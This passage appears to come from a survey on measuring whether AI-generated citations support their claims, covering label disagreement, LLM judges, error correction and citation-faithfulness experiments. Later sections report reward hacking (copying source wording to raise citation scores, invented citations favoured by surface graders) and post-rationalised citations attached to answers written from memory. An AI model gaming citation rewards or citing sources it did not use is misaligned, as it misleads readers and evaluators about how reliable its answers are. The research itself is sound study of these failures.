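One curve was enough for most pairs. For 20% of the pairs, the mixture included a second curve with more than a fifth of the total weight. Where the mixture and the single curve differed, the mixture usually predicted the held-back ratings better. People disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful and whether a statement must be true if someone "confessed" it. New raters would probably split in the same way.

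More context did not reduce disagreement either. In a smaller experiment, raters saw two single words, two sentences, or a paragraph followed by a sentence, and the variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the experiment exploratory, and part of the rise could be because longer texts are more tiring to judge. Still, the results give no reason to expect that showing annotators a whole web page would settle their disagreements.

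The raters were crowd workers with deliberately brief instructions. Stricter guidelines, like those for AIS, could make raters agree more by telling them how much they may infer. Their verdicts would then reflect the guidelines' definition of support, which may differ from an ordinary reader's.

### What a majority label hides

Suppose that 60% of careful readers would accept sentence (1) of the drug X answer, "Drug X lowers blood pressure by 6 mmHg", and 40% would reject it. If a benchmark takes the majority vote of three such readers, the label will be "supported" with a probability of

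0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

and "not supported" otherwise. Two separate panels of three would give the sentence opposite labels 46% of the time. Whichever label it gets, it looks the same in the benchmark as one on which everybody agreed, and a verifier that gives the other verdict loses a mark.

Real labels are also unstable. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski converted their slider ratings into the five datasets' labels, the new majority label matched the published one for only 65% to 79% of pairs, depending on the dataset. The conversion probably caused some of the mismatches, since the original annotators of most datasets had chosen between labels instead of moving a slider. FaithBench has a "questionable" category for disputed cases, but LLM-AggreFact has only two labels, so readers can't tell its disputed cases from its clear ones.

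### Faulty answer keys

Seo and colleagues studied how much wrong and disputed labels affect the ranking of verifiers. They drew claims from 14 benchmarks: the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact, SciFact, and two collections that require more complex reasoning, Hover and CoverBench. Automatic filters first removed about 45% of the examples, mostly because the claims could not be verified as written. The researchers then balanced the labels, which left 1,749 claims.

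Checking every label by hand would have taken too long, so they used language models to find the suspicious ones:

1. Four models judged each claim and explained their verdicts. At least one model disagreed with the published label for 40% of the claims.
2. Three LLM judges examined the explanations behind these disagreements. One checked whether the explanation covered the whole claim, one whether its reasoning matched its verdict, and one whether each step was sound. Only 344 claims passed all three checks.
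3. Two of the researchers read each of the 344 claims with the model's explanation and decided whether the label or the model was wrong, or whether the case was debatable.

In a set of 1,749 claims, researchers found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and 159 ambiguous claims (9.1%). In the other 68 cases they examined, the model was wrong. The researchers agreed with each other on only 52.4% of the cases at first and had to review many of the rest.

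Most of the wrong labels were on supported claims. After the corrections and removals, the claims labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 in AggreFact-CNN and from 50 to 29 in ExpertQA. Verifiers that accepted the relabelled claims had been correct but were scored as wrong. Some of the "unsupported" claims that Hobbs and Hinson's models missed in AggreFact-CNN may therefore have been supported, and labelling errors may partly explain the low scores on ExpertQA.

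Cleaning the data raised every verifier's score and changed the order near the top. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels:

| Verifier | Original labels | Rank | Cleaned labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

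MiniCheck scored slightly higher than o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of the time, before the data was cleaned, but four points lower afterward. Part of the reason is that its verdicts on ambiguous claims matched the published labels more often than those of any other verifier in the ranking. Because those claims have no clear answer, matching their labels is weak evidence that a verifier is accurate.

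The cleaning procedure may favour general language models. The researchers reviewed a claim only if at least one of four general models had made a good case against its label, so any wrong labels that all four accepted stayed in the data. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but other general models probably reason in similar ways. MiniCheck, a small specialised verifier, may make different errors, which would be less likely to match the remaining wrong labels and be counted as correct.

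Seo and colleagues also warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the original benchmarks, because they filtered and resampled the claims and did not check most labels by hand. Their finding that cleaning the labels can reverse the order of two verifiers is more informative, and it is another reason to distrust small gaps at the top of the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard.

### LLM judges and NIST's assessors

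The largest direct comparison of people and a language model on citations comes from TREC 2024. Thakur and colleagues had NIST's assessors and GPT-4o judge sentences from 45 sets of answers, each against the first passage that it cited. For 22 topics, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. These are the shares of 6,742 sentences that received each label:

| Label | NIST assessors | GPT-4o |
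|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% |

GPT-4o and the other judge gave the same label 56% of the time. Given how often each used each label, they would agree 34% of the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.33. GPT-4o was clearly more lenient. It sometimes gave partial support to a sentence that only shared the passage's theme, and it could miss an unsupported detail at the end of a sentence.

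The scores for whole systems nevertheless agreed well, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79. A judge that is about equally lenient towards all systems raises their scores without changing their order, and errors on individual sentences partly cancel out when averaged.

For another 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Thakur and colleagues think assessors then overruled only obvious mistakes. People may also accept a label because it was suggested to them, so the higher figure is weaker evidence that GPT-4o was right. The organisers of a related competition kept language models out of the human annotation for a similar reason, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026).

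To find out who was right when GPT-4o and the human assessors disagreed, Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disputed sentences from scratch. Where the assessors had worked unaided, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. Thakur and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people. The result suggests that many of the disagreements counted as model errors in such comparisons are mistakes in the human label. But it depends on one person's judgment, and that person may have been more lenient than the assessors. They judged half of the disputed sentences fully supported, while the assessors had judged 47% of them unsupported.

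The competition's 2025 edition used GPT-OSS 120B as the judge. The human and automatic rankings were again broadly similar, and the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* calls the model a reliable substitute at the level of whole systems. But individual systems could rank very differently. With half marks for partial support, the assessors gave two systems almost the same citation recall, 0.487 and 0.484, while the model gave them 0.567 and 0.793. The first fell from 16th place to 25th, and the second rose from 17th to 6th. Only 17 topics had human verdicts, and some of the assessors' labels may have been wrong, but a difference that large would mislead anyone choosing between the two systems.

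The passages in the 2024 test were typically only 500 to 1,000 characters long, so high agreement on them does not show that a judge can find one qualifying sentence in a long report.

### Prompts, languages and favouritism

The same judge can be more or less accurate depending on how the evaluator asks. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had one model, Qwen3-235B, judge whether answers were faithful to their evidence in German, French, Spanish and Hindi. These are its average balanced accuracies with different methods:

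| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Debate between several copies of the model | 67.0% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 74.9% |
| Plain instruction | 76.7% |
| The guidelines written for human annotators | 78.0% |
| Checklist of questions (the better of two methods) | 78.1% |

The most elaborate method did worst, so extra discussion doesn't necessarily improve a verdict. Sheth and colleagues' own method reached 81.6%, but it was also trained on labelled English examples, so the comparison is uneven.

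Language mattered even more on another dataset, which tests summaries of news articles. With the plain instruction, the judge was 77.9% accurate in Spanish and 54.7% accurate in Amharic, which is close to guessing. An evaluator who has tested a judge only in English can't assume that it works equally well in other languages.

Adding worked examples to the prompt can help too. When Seo and colleagues added nine, almost every model they tested improved. o1's score on the cleaned data rose from 85.4 to 88.7, a larger gain than the gap between o1 and the next-ranked model.

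A judge may also favour its own answers, as models did in the FACTS Grounding study. If the judge is more lenient towards one system than another, its errors don't cancel out when an evaluator compares the two systems' scores.

### How judge error alters a score

Simple arithmetic shows how far judge error can shift a score. Let *p* be the true share of claims that have support. The judge accepts a share *s* of the supported claims (its sensitivity) and rejects a share *t* of the unsupported ones (its specificity). The observed score *q* includes the supported claims that the judge rightly accepts and the unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts:

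*q* = *sp* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for LLM judges and traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. The correction works as long as *s* + *t* is greater than 1, which means the judge is better than chance.

Take an illustrative judge with *s* = 0.95 and *t* = 0.70:

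| True support rate | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 12% | 69% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 3% | 88.5% |

The judge scores the weaker system nine points too high and the stronger one slightly too low. It overestimates any system whose true support rate is below about 86%, because it wrongly accepts more of that system's claims than it wrongly rejects.

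The judge also makes systems look more alike. If *s* and *t* are the same for both systems, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by *s* + *t* − 1, known as Youden's *J*. Here *J* is 0.65, so a true gap of 30 points appears as 19.5. *J* also equals twice the judge's balanced accuracy minus 1. The best verifier on LLM-AggreFact has a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, which gives a *J* of 0.59, so it would shrink a true gap of 10 points to about six.

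### When the judge's errors differ between systems

With equal error rates, the better system still comes first. But a judge is likely to catch an invented number more often than a missing "may", so its *t* depends on the kinds of errors that a system makes. In this invented comparison, system A makes crude errors and system B makes subtle ones. The judge accepts 95% of supported claims from both:

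| System | True support rate | *t* | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: crude errors, such as invented numbers | 80% | 0.9 | 78% |
| B: subtle distortions, such as certainty inflation | 75% | 0.5 | 83.75% |

System B is five points worse, but the verdicts rank it first by almost six points. Checking more answers would only measure this wrong difference more precisely.

Correcting the scores can make the reversal worse. Suppose the evaluator estimates *t* from a mixture of both systems' claims, gets 0.7, and applies the formula to both. System A's corrected score is 74% and system B's is 83%, so B's false lead grows from about six points to nine. With the right *t* for each system, the formula returns the true scores, 80% for A and 75% for B.

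*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. The judges decided whether two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had answered exam questions correctly. This task differs from checking citations, but the arithmetic is the same. On biology questions, one judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, hardly better than chance. The other judge had a similar gap. In the harder of the two subjects tested, a correction that used the same error rates for both models confidently ranked the less accurate one first.

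Uncorrected scores could also be misleading. In mathematics, the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but Mistral Large's uncorrected verdicts put the less accurate model 4.6 points ahead.

Nobody has shown how often this happens with citation scores. People rated two TREC systems equally, but GPT-OSS 120B rated them 23 points apart, which suggests that it can happen. Verifiers are also worse at recognising exaggeration and lost qualifiers than wrong numbers or names, so a developer could raise a system's score by replacing crude errors with subtle ones.

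### What human labels can correct

The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of claims from each system and measure *s* and *t* separately. This takes many labels, because only the unsupported claims in the sample provide information about *t*. If 80% of 200 labelled claims are supported, the estimate of *t* is based on the other 40. With a true *t* of 0.70, its 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

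This uncertainty carries over to the corrected score. For the illustrative judge with *s* = 0.95 and *t* = 0.70, the margin of error would be about 6 points even with an unlimited supply of automatic verdicts. Using only the human verdicts, which accepted 80% of the 200 claims, would give a margin of 5.5 points. The formula removes the judge's bias, but in this case the automatic verdicts don't make the estimate more precise.

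The PPI++ method uses the labels more efficiently. It starts with the share of claims that people accepted in the labelled sample. If the judge accepted a larger share of claims in the full set than in that sample, PPI++ raises the estimate by a fraction of the difference. If the judge accepted a smaller share, PPI++ lowers it in the same way. In the same example, its margin would be about 4 points. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen formula. But PPI++ generally needs labels for each system, so comparing ten systems takes ten labelled samples.

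Reusing one set of error rates saves money but assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on all the items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an automatic judge to decide whether 65,704 pairs of items from peer reviews were similar. The paper estimated *s* as 61 out of 70 and *t* as 91 out of 94 from labelled pairs, then corrected the totals. None of the labelled pairs came from two human reviewers, so applying the rates to such pairs was, in the paper's words, "a plausible but untested assumption". Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system, with its uncertainty, before relying on shared rates. This requires labelling some items from each system, which reduces the saving.

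All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the assessors overlook supporting sentences, as some did at TREC, the correction will carry their mistakes into the final score.

### Several judges

Using several judges reduces errors that they do not share. If three judges each had *s* = 0.95 and *t* = 0.70 and their errors were independent, a majority vote would accept 99% of supported claims and reject 78% of unsupported ones, but it would require three times as many judgments. If all three made the same errors, the vote would give the same verdicts as a single judge.

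Evidence from TREC suggests that model judges share many errors. Thakur and colleagues gave the disputed sentences to a second model, Llama 3.1 405B. For sentences from topics where the human assessors had worked unaided, Llama's kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o but −0.20 with the assessors. Both models may have been right in some of the cases where they agreed. But a panel of models could also be unanimous because they all apply the label "partial support" too readily, so their agreement can't replace comparing their verdicts with people's.

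Disagreement between models is still a useful warning. In Seo and colleagues' study, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on 85.3% of the clear claims and 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. An evaluator could have people review the claims on which models disagree. In that study, filtering by models reduced the claims for human review from 1,749 to 344. Each took about four minutes to review, so reading all 344 twice would take roughly 46 hours. Errors that all the models share would not reach a person this way, so people should also check some randomly chosen claims.

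### Graded labels and reported disagreement

More labels can make verdicts less arbitrary. For *CiteEval*, Xu and colleagues averaged three annotators' ratings of each sentence on a five-point scale, and the annotators agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.774). About 28% of the ratings were from 2 to 4, and with only two labels, annotators would have had to pass or fail these cases.

Graded labels have their own drawbacks. People and models at TREC disagreed most about partial support, so adding a middle label gives judges another boundary to disagree about. Correcting for judge error requires two error rates with two labels but six with three, because each true label can be mistaken for either of the other two. Averaging can also hide disagreement, since an average rating of 3 may mean that everyone found the citation mediocre or that one person gave it 1 and another gave it 5.

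Pavlick and Kwiatkowski propose keeping the whole distribution of human ratings and testing whether models can predict it. They trained BERT, an early language model, on each dataset and compared its probabilities with the ratings. BERT was sometimes certain when people were split and uncertain when they agreed. Newer models may do better, but readers should not take a verifier's score of 0.6 to mean that 60% of people would accept the claim.

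Collecting full distributions of ratings is affordable for short sentences, for which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski paid 30 cents per 20 ratings. But at four minutes per verdict, 50 ratings of one difficult claim would take more than three hours. Having two or three people judge a sample and reporting the score as a range takes less work. If they all accept 75 of 100 claims, all reject 15 and disagree on 10, the support rate is between 75% and 85%, depending on how strict the reader is. If another system scores 80% on the same sample, the labels do not show which system is better.

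## What a supporting citation does not show

An answer about drug X can be false even if careful readers agree that its sources fully support every sentence, because source [1] may be wrong. The model may also have written the answer from memory and then looked for a source. If its developer trained it to get high citation scores, those scores may have risen without the answers becoming more reliable.

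### When the source is wrong

If the journal retracted the drug X trial because someone had invented the blood pressure readings, source [1] would still contain the same words, so a verifier would still accept the claim that the drug lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than placebo. It would also accept the claim if a larger trial had since overturned the result, or if [1] were a page that another language model had written and no trial had taken place.

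Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality out of AIS. They wanted to avoid absolute judgments about whether a statement is true, so they treat the source as a reference and assume that a system can select sources for trustworthiness. An evaluator who wants to judge factuality needs a measure of source quality as well as AIS. Leaving source quality out keeps the annotator's task manageable, because anyone can compare a sentence with a paragraph by reading both, but an annotator would have to search elsewhere to find out that a journal has retracted a trial.

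Some evaluations now rate the evidence as well. CiteEval's annotators could mark a citation down if the system had retrieved a more credible source. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, tested deep research systems on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants and gave each report four scores:

- **Final Answer:** the share of the experts' facts that the report contains.
- **Evidence Support:** the share of cited claims that the source fully supports.
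- **Evidence Quality:** whether the report contains the type of evidence that the question asked for.
- **Evidence Synthesis:** whether the report comments on how several sources relate to each other.

Good evidence scores did not guarantee the most complete answer. The researchers' own model, DR Tulu-8B, was competitive on the three evidence scores but recovered fewer of the experts' facts than systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini. The quality score also covers only the type of evidence, so a clinical trial does not score lower for having been retracted.

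Sources can also conflict. If source [1] reports that drug X lowered blood pressure and source [3] reports that it had no effect, an answer can cite either one and pass the "according to" test. Citing both after the same sentence may lower the score, because a judge who reads them together could decide that they don't support the sentence. The Evidence Synthesis score would favour an answer that mentions the disagreement, but its definition requires only that the report comment on how the sources relate, not that it weigh the two trials sensibly.

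### Whether the model used the source

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation from a faithful one. "Faithful" here describes how the model arrived at its claim, not whether a text agrees with its source. A citation of document *a* for claim *c* is faithful if

- the system retrieved *a*,
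- *a* supports *c*, which makes the citation correct, and
- *a* causally affected *c*.

Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that states this. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already known the answer and then found a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same sentence and citation in both cases.

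To find out whether post-rationalisation happens, they tested Command R+, a model trained to answer from retrieved documents, on questions that people had typed into a search engine:

1. The model answered each question from five retrieved documents, with citations.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase from the answer, typically about four tokens long, and added it to the end of another document.
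3. The model answered again with the altered document among its sources.
4. If the same phrase appeared in the new answer, the researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered document for it.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in "Rocky". The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model then cited that text along with its original sources. These are the results for the cases in which the phrase reappeared:

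| Document that received the phrase | Cases | Altered document cited |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

Wallat and colleagues' figure of 57% is the share of planted phrases that received a citation, for one model in the worst of three conditions. It leaves out the cases in which the phrase did not reappear. If none of those counted as post-rationalisation, the rate would be 39% of all 702 cases. The figure also doesn't measure the share of ordinary citations that the model added afterwards, although the abstract summarises it as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a work on designing trustworthy AI systems, repeats it as a share of citations in current systems.

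The altered documents mostly did not support the claim, so a good verifier should have rejected those citations anyway. The experiment shows that the model sometimes chooses citations by matching words. It plausibly chose some of its correct citations the same way, but the experiment does not show how many.

### A reproduction with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a comparison that the original lacked. They subtracted the rate at which the model cited the passage without the planted words:

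effect of planting = P(cites passage | words planted) − P(cites passage | no words planted)

The control matters most when the answer already cites the passage for another sentence. If a citation of that passage anywhere in the answer counts, planting lowered the citation rate from 100% to between 79% and 90%. The rate without planting was 100% because the researchers had selected passages that the answer cited. Without this comparison, the rate after planting would look like evidence of widespread post-rationalisation.

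In their main test, Khan and Bhuyan added four words to a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. The model moved its citation to that passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+. One possible reason is that Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original source. Command R+ cited about three documents per statement and could add another.

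Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have produced this result by following its instructions. They had told it to answer only from the passages, and the passage it cited did contain the planted words. They did not check a sample of cases by hand to see how often this explanation applied.

### Removing or altering the source

A more direct test is to take the source away. *The Deterministic Horizon* defines a counterfactual attribution score for document *d* and claim *c*:

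CAS(*d*, *c*) = Pr(*c* | *d* present) − Pr(*c* | *d* removed)

If the model generates a claim with probability 0.95 when it has the document and 0.20 when it doesn't, the score is 0.75. The score is 0 if the model learned the claim in training and generates it with probability 0.95 with or without the document.

A page can also score 0 even though the model relied on it. If two retrieved pages both report the drug X trial, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, so both would score 0. The evaluator would have to remove both pages to see their effect.

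Altering the source avoids some of this ambiguity. An evaluator could change 6 mmHg to 9 mmHg on every page and see which number the model reports. If it still reports 6, the number probably came from memory. Reporting 6 may be reasonable if that is the correct figure, but it would be a fault to cite a page that gives 9 as support for it.

*Proof-of-Use* (2025) builds a similar idea into the training of deep research agents. A program alters the evidence that the agent cites and measures how much this changes the agent's judgment of whether the evidence is helpful. The training rewards the agent for being sensitive to the alteration. This is still indirect evidence of use, since an agent could recognise that a page has become less helpful and write the same answer from memory.

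van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instead. They ran it twice on the same question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, to see which values changed the model's tendency to add a citation.

When the question was "What is the capital of Uganda?" and the document named Kampala, the important values included those for the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but copying these values was enough to restore or remove the tendency to cite. These values seem to encode that the document mentions the same country. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that whether the model cites a document depends largely on matching names, in a process that can run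 separately from the one that produces the answer.

The researchers could also partly control this process. A 20% boost to the parts of the model they had identified restored more than 90% of missing citations. On harder questions that needed several documents, the same change raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations only from 0.1% to 2.4%. The evidence comes from one small model and mostly from questions about single facts, so larger models may cite differently.

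### When it matters how the model found the answer

A reader who opens source [1] and finds the figure of 240 patients can reasonably ignore how the model arrived at the sentence, because the page supports it either way. People also look up references for things they already know, and those references are just as useful.

Whether the model based its answer on the cited source matters more when the reader relies on the source's reputation instead of reading it. van Dort and Heuss give the example of a medical system that recalls an answer about drug interactions and attaches a document that happens to confirm it. The citation is correct, but a patient who can't assess the document may assume that the system based its advice on the medical literature.

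Whether a model answers from its sources or from memory also matters when the sources change. If a hospital replaces an old guideline with a new one, a model that answers from the documents should change its advice. One that answers from memory may repeat the old advice and look for a page that still supports it. Starting from a conclusion is also risky when sources conflict, because the model can often find one page that supports the conclusion and ignore several that contradict it.

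Wallat and colleagues suggest that when a model answers from memory, it should leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source. But either choice would lower citation recall, so training a model to maximise recall would discourage it from disclosing that it had used its memory.

### Training a model on citation scores

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used the ALCE measures as rewards in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*. They first trained Llama-2-7B on ChatGPT answers that included citations. They then gave it a reward of 0.2 for each expected piece of information, each sentence and each citation that passed ALCE's check, and a penalty of 0.2 for each one that failed.

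On explanatory questions from the ELI5 dataset, citation recall rose from 49.7% to 60.9% and citation precision from 45.7% to 60.2%, while correctness fell slightly, from 12.0% to 11.5%. All three improved on another dataset, ASQA. However, the citation rewards came from TRUE's entailment model, which ALCE also uses for scoring, so some of the gain in citation scores may come from learning what this verifier accepts.

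Huang and colleagues also trained models without the reward for correctness, in a simpler setup:

| Dataset | Correctness, all rewards | Correctness, citation rewards only | Citation recall, all rewards | Citation recall, citation rewards only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 40.2% | 39.8% | 77.7% | 79.4% |
| QAMPARI | 17.5% | 12.6% | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| ELI5 | 11.9% | 11.2% | 61.3% | 62.9% |

On QAMPARI, where each question has a list of answers, the model found over a quarter fewer of the expected answers, and its citations were no better. The losses on the other two datasets were small. This is moderate evidence that citation rewards alone lead to less informative answers. It is consistent with the 2023 audit, in which the search engines with more precise citations seemed less useful.

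A test on ExpertQA, which the model had not seen in training, shows more clearly that support can improve with little change in accuracy. The share of sentences with support rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, but the share of claims that were factual, as measured by FActScore, barely changed (83.5% to 83.8%). The model's answers also contained 14% fewer sentences. The rewards did not depend on source quality, although Huang and colleagues warn that the web collection used for some of the questions contains a lot of noisy and biased material.

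When they read 30 of the trained model's answers, they noticed that the answers stayed closer to the wording of the passages. Shao and colleagues treat word-for-word copying to raise citation precision as a way to exploit the reward. They trained DR Tulu with grading criteria that a language model kept updating as the answers changed, and they give this copying as an example of behaviour that new criteria can penalise. Their example shows that developers take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how common the copying is.

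DR Tulu's training also included a separate citation reward. The model's score on a test of scientific literature reviews, which includes citation precision and recall, rose from 72.3 to 88.3 during reinforcement learning. But when Shao and colleagues continued one training run both with and without the citation reward, the results were similar, so the broader grading criteria probably explain most of the gain.

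A later reward could encourage copying directly. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), 60% of the citation reward comes from an F1 score and 40% from formatting. The judge's instructions define a statement as fully supported when the source supports "most information" in it and the two texts are "almost identical". A copied sentence meets that definition, and "Drug X slows kidney disease" might too, since it differs from the source by little more than the word "may".

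Developers also guard against excessive citation. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews and replies to them, penalizes more than 3.5 citations per source. A model can still gain by adding citations up to that limit, unless another part of the reward depends on whether they are useful.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examines what happens when a grader counts citations without checking them. The main experiment compared open models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Asking for citations sharply increased invented ones in the post-trained models, and the change was 47.8 percentage points larger than in the same models before post-training. A grader that looked only at surface features of the citations preferred the post-trained models'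 answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

This does not prove that rewards cause models to invent sources. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase invention most where inventing a source was most tempting, but that did not happen. The models may simply have been following the instruction to provide citations. Settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

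Rewarding only correct answers doesn't seem to improve citations either. Khan and Bhuyan gave their planting test to three search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Two agents followed the planted words about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often on one dataset. The study would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. But the agents received fixed passages instead of running their own searches, so they may behave differently in normal use.

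Citation scores can also improve when they are not used as the reward. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) changed how a model represents citation markers, so that "[1]" carries information about the content of the first document rather than just a number. The paper reports average improvements on ALCE of 5.8% in citation quality and 17.4% in correctness over the best earlier method. The model had less opportunity to exploit the verifier because it was not trained on the verifier's rewards, but these scores still do not show whether the model used the documents it cited.

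Khan and Bhuyan propose penalising a model during training whenever it cites a passage because of words planted there. This would target the model's use of sources more directly than rewarding it for supporting citations. But a model might learn to ignore words added to the end of a passage, where their test always puts them, and still choose its other citations by matching words.

### Whether readers check

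Unsupported citations would do less harm if readers opened them and noticed the problem. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment, found that participants given references spent more time on their first search task and clicked on its page more often. The researchers expected these participants to notice invalid links. Despite the extra attention, invalid links in the first task did not significantly affect how much participants trusted that answer or later ones, though some may have noticed the links without changing their ratings.

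*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) recorded whether participants checked a chatbot's citations with their mouse. Participants trusted answers less when they checked the citations, but they may have checked because they were already suspicious. Some answers had random citations, and when participants checked these, their average trust rating was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. The difference was not significant, and with only 193 checked questions the margin of error is about 0.4 points. Random citations therefore did not clearly raise trust once participants had checked them.

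For readers who don't check citations, their presence may matter more than their content. Wallat and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the presence or absence of citations can influence trust, though they add that the effect of misleading citations needs further testing. An invalid link is one of the easier faults to notice, so readers who miss it are unlikely to notice when a working link leads to a page that is on the right subject but doesn't make the claim.
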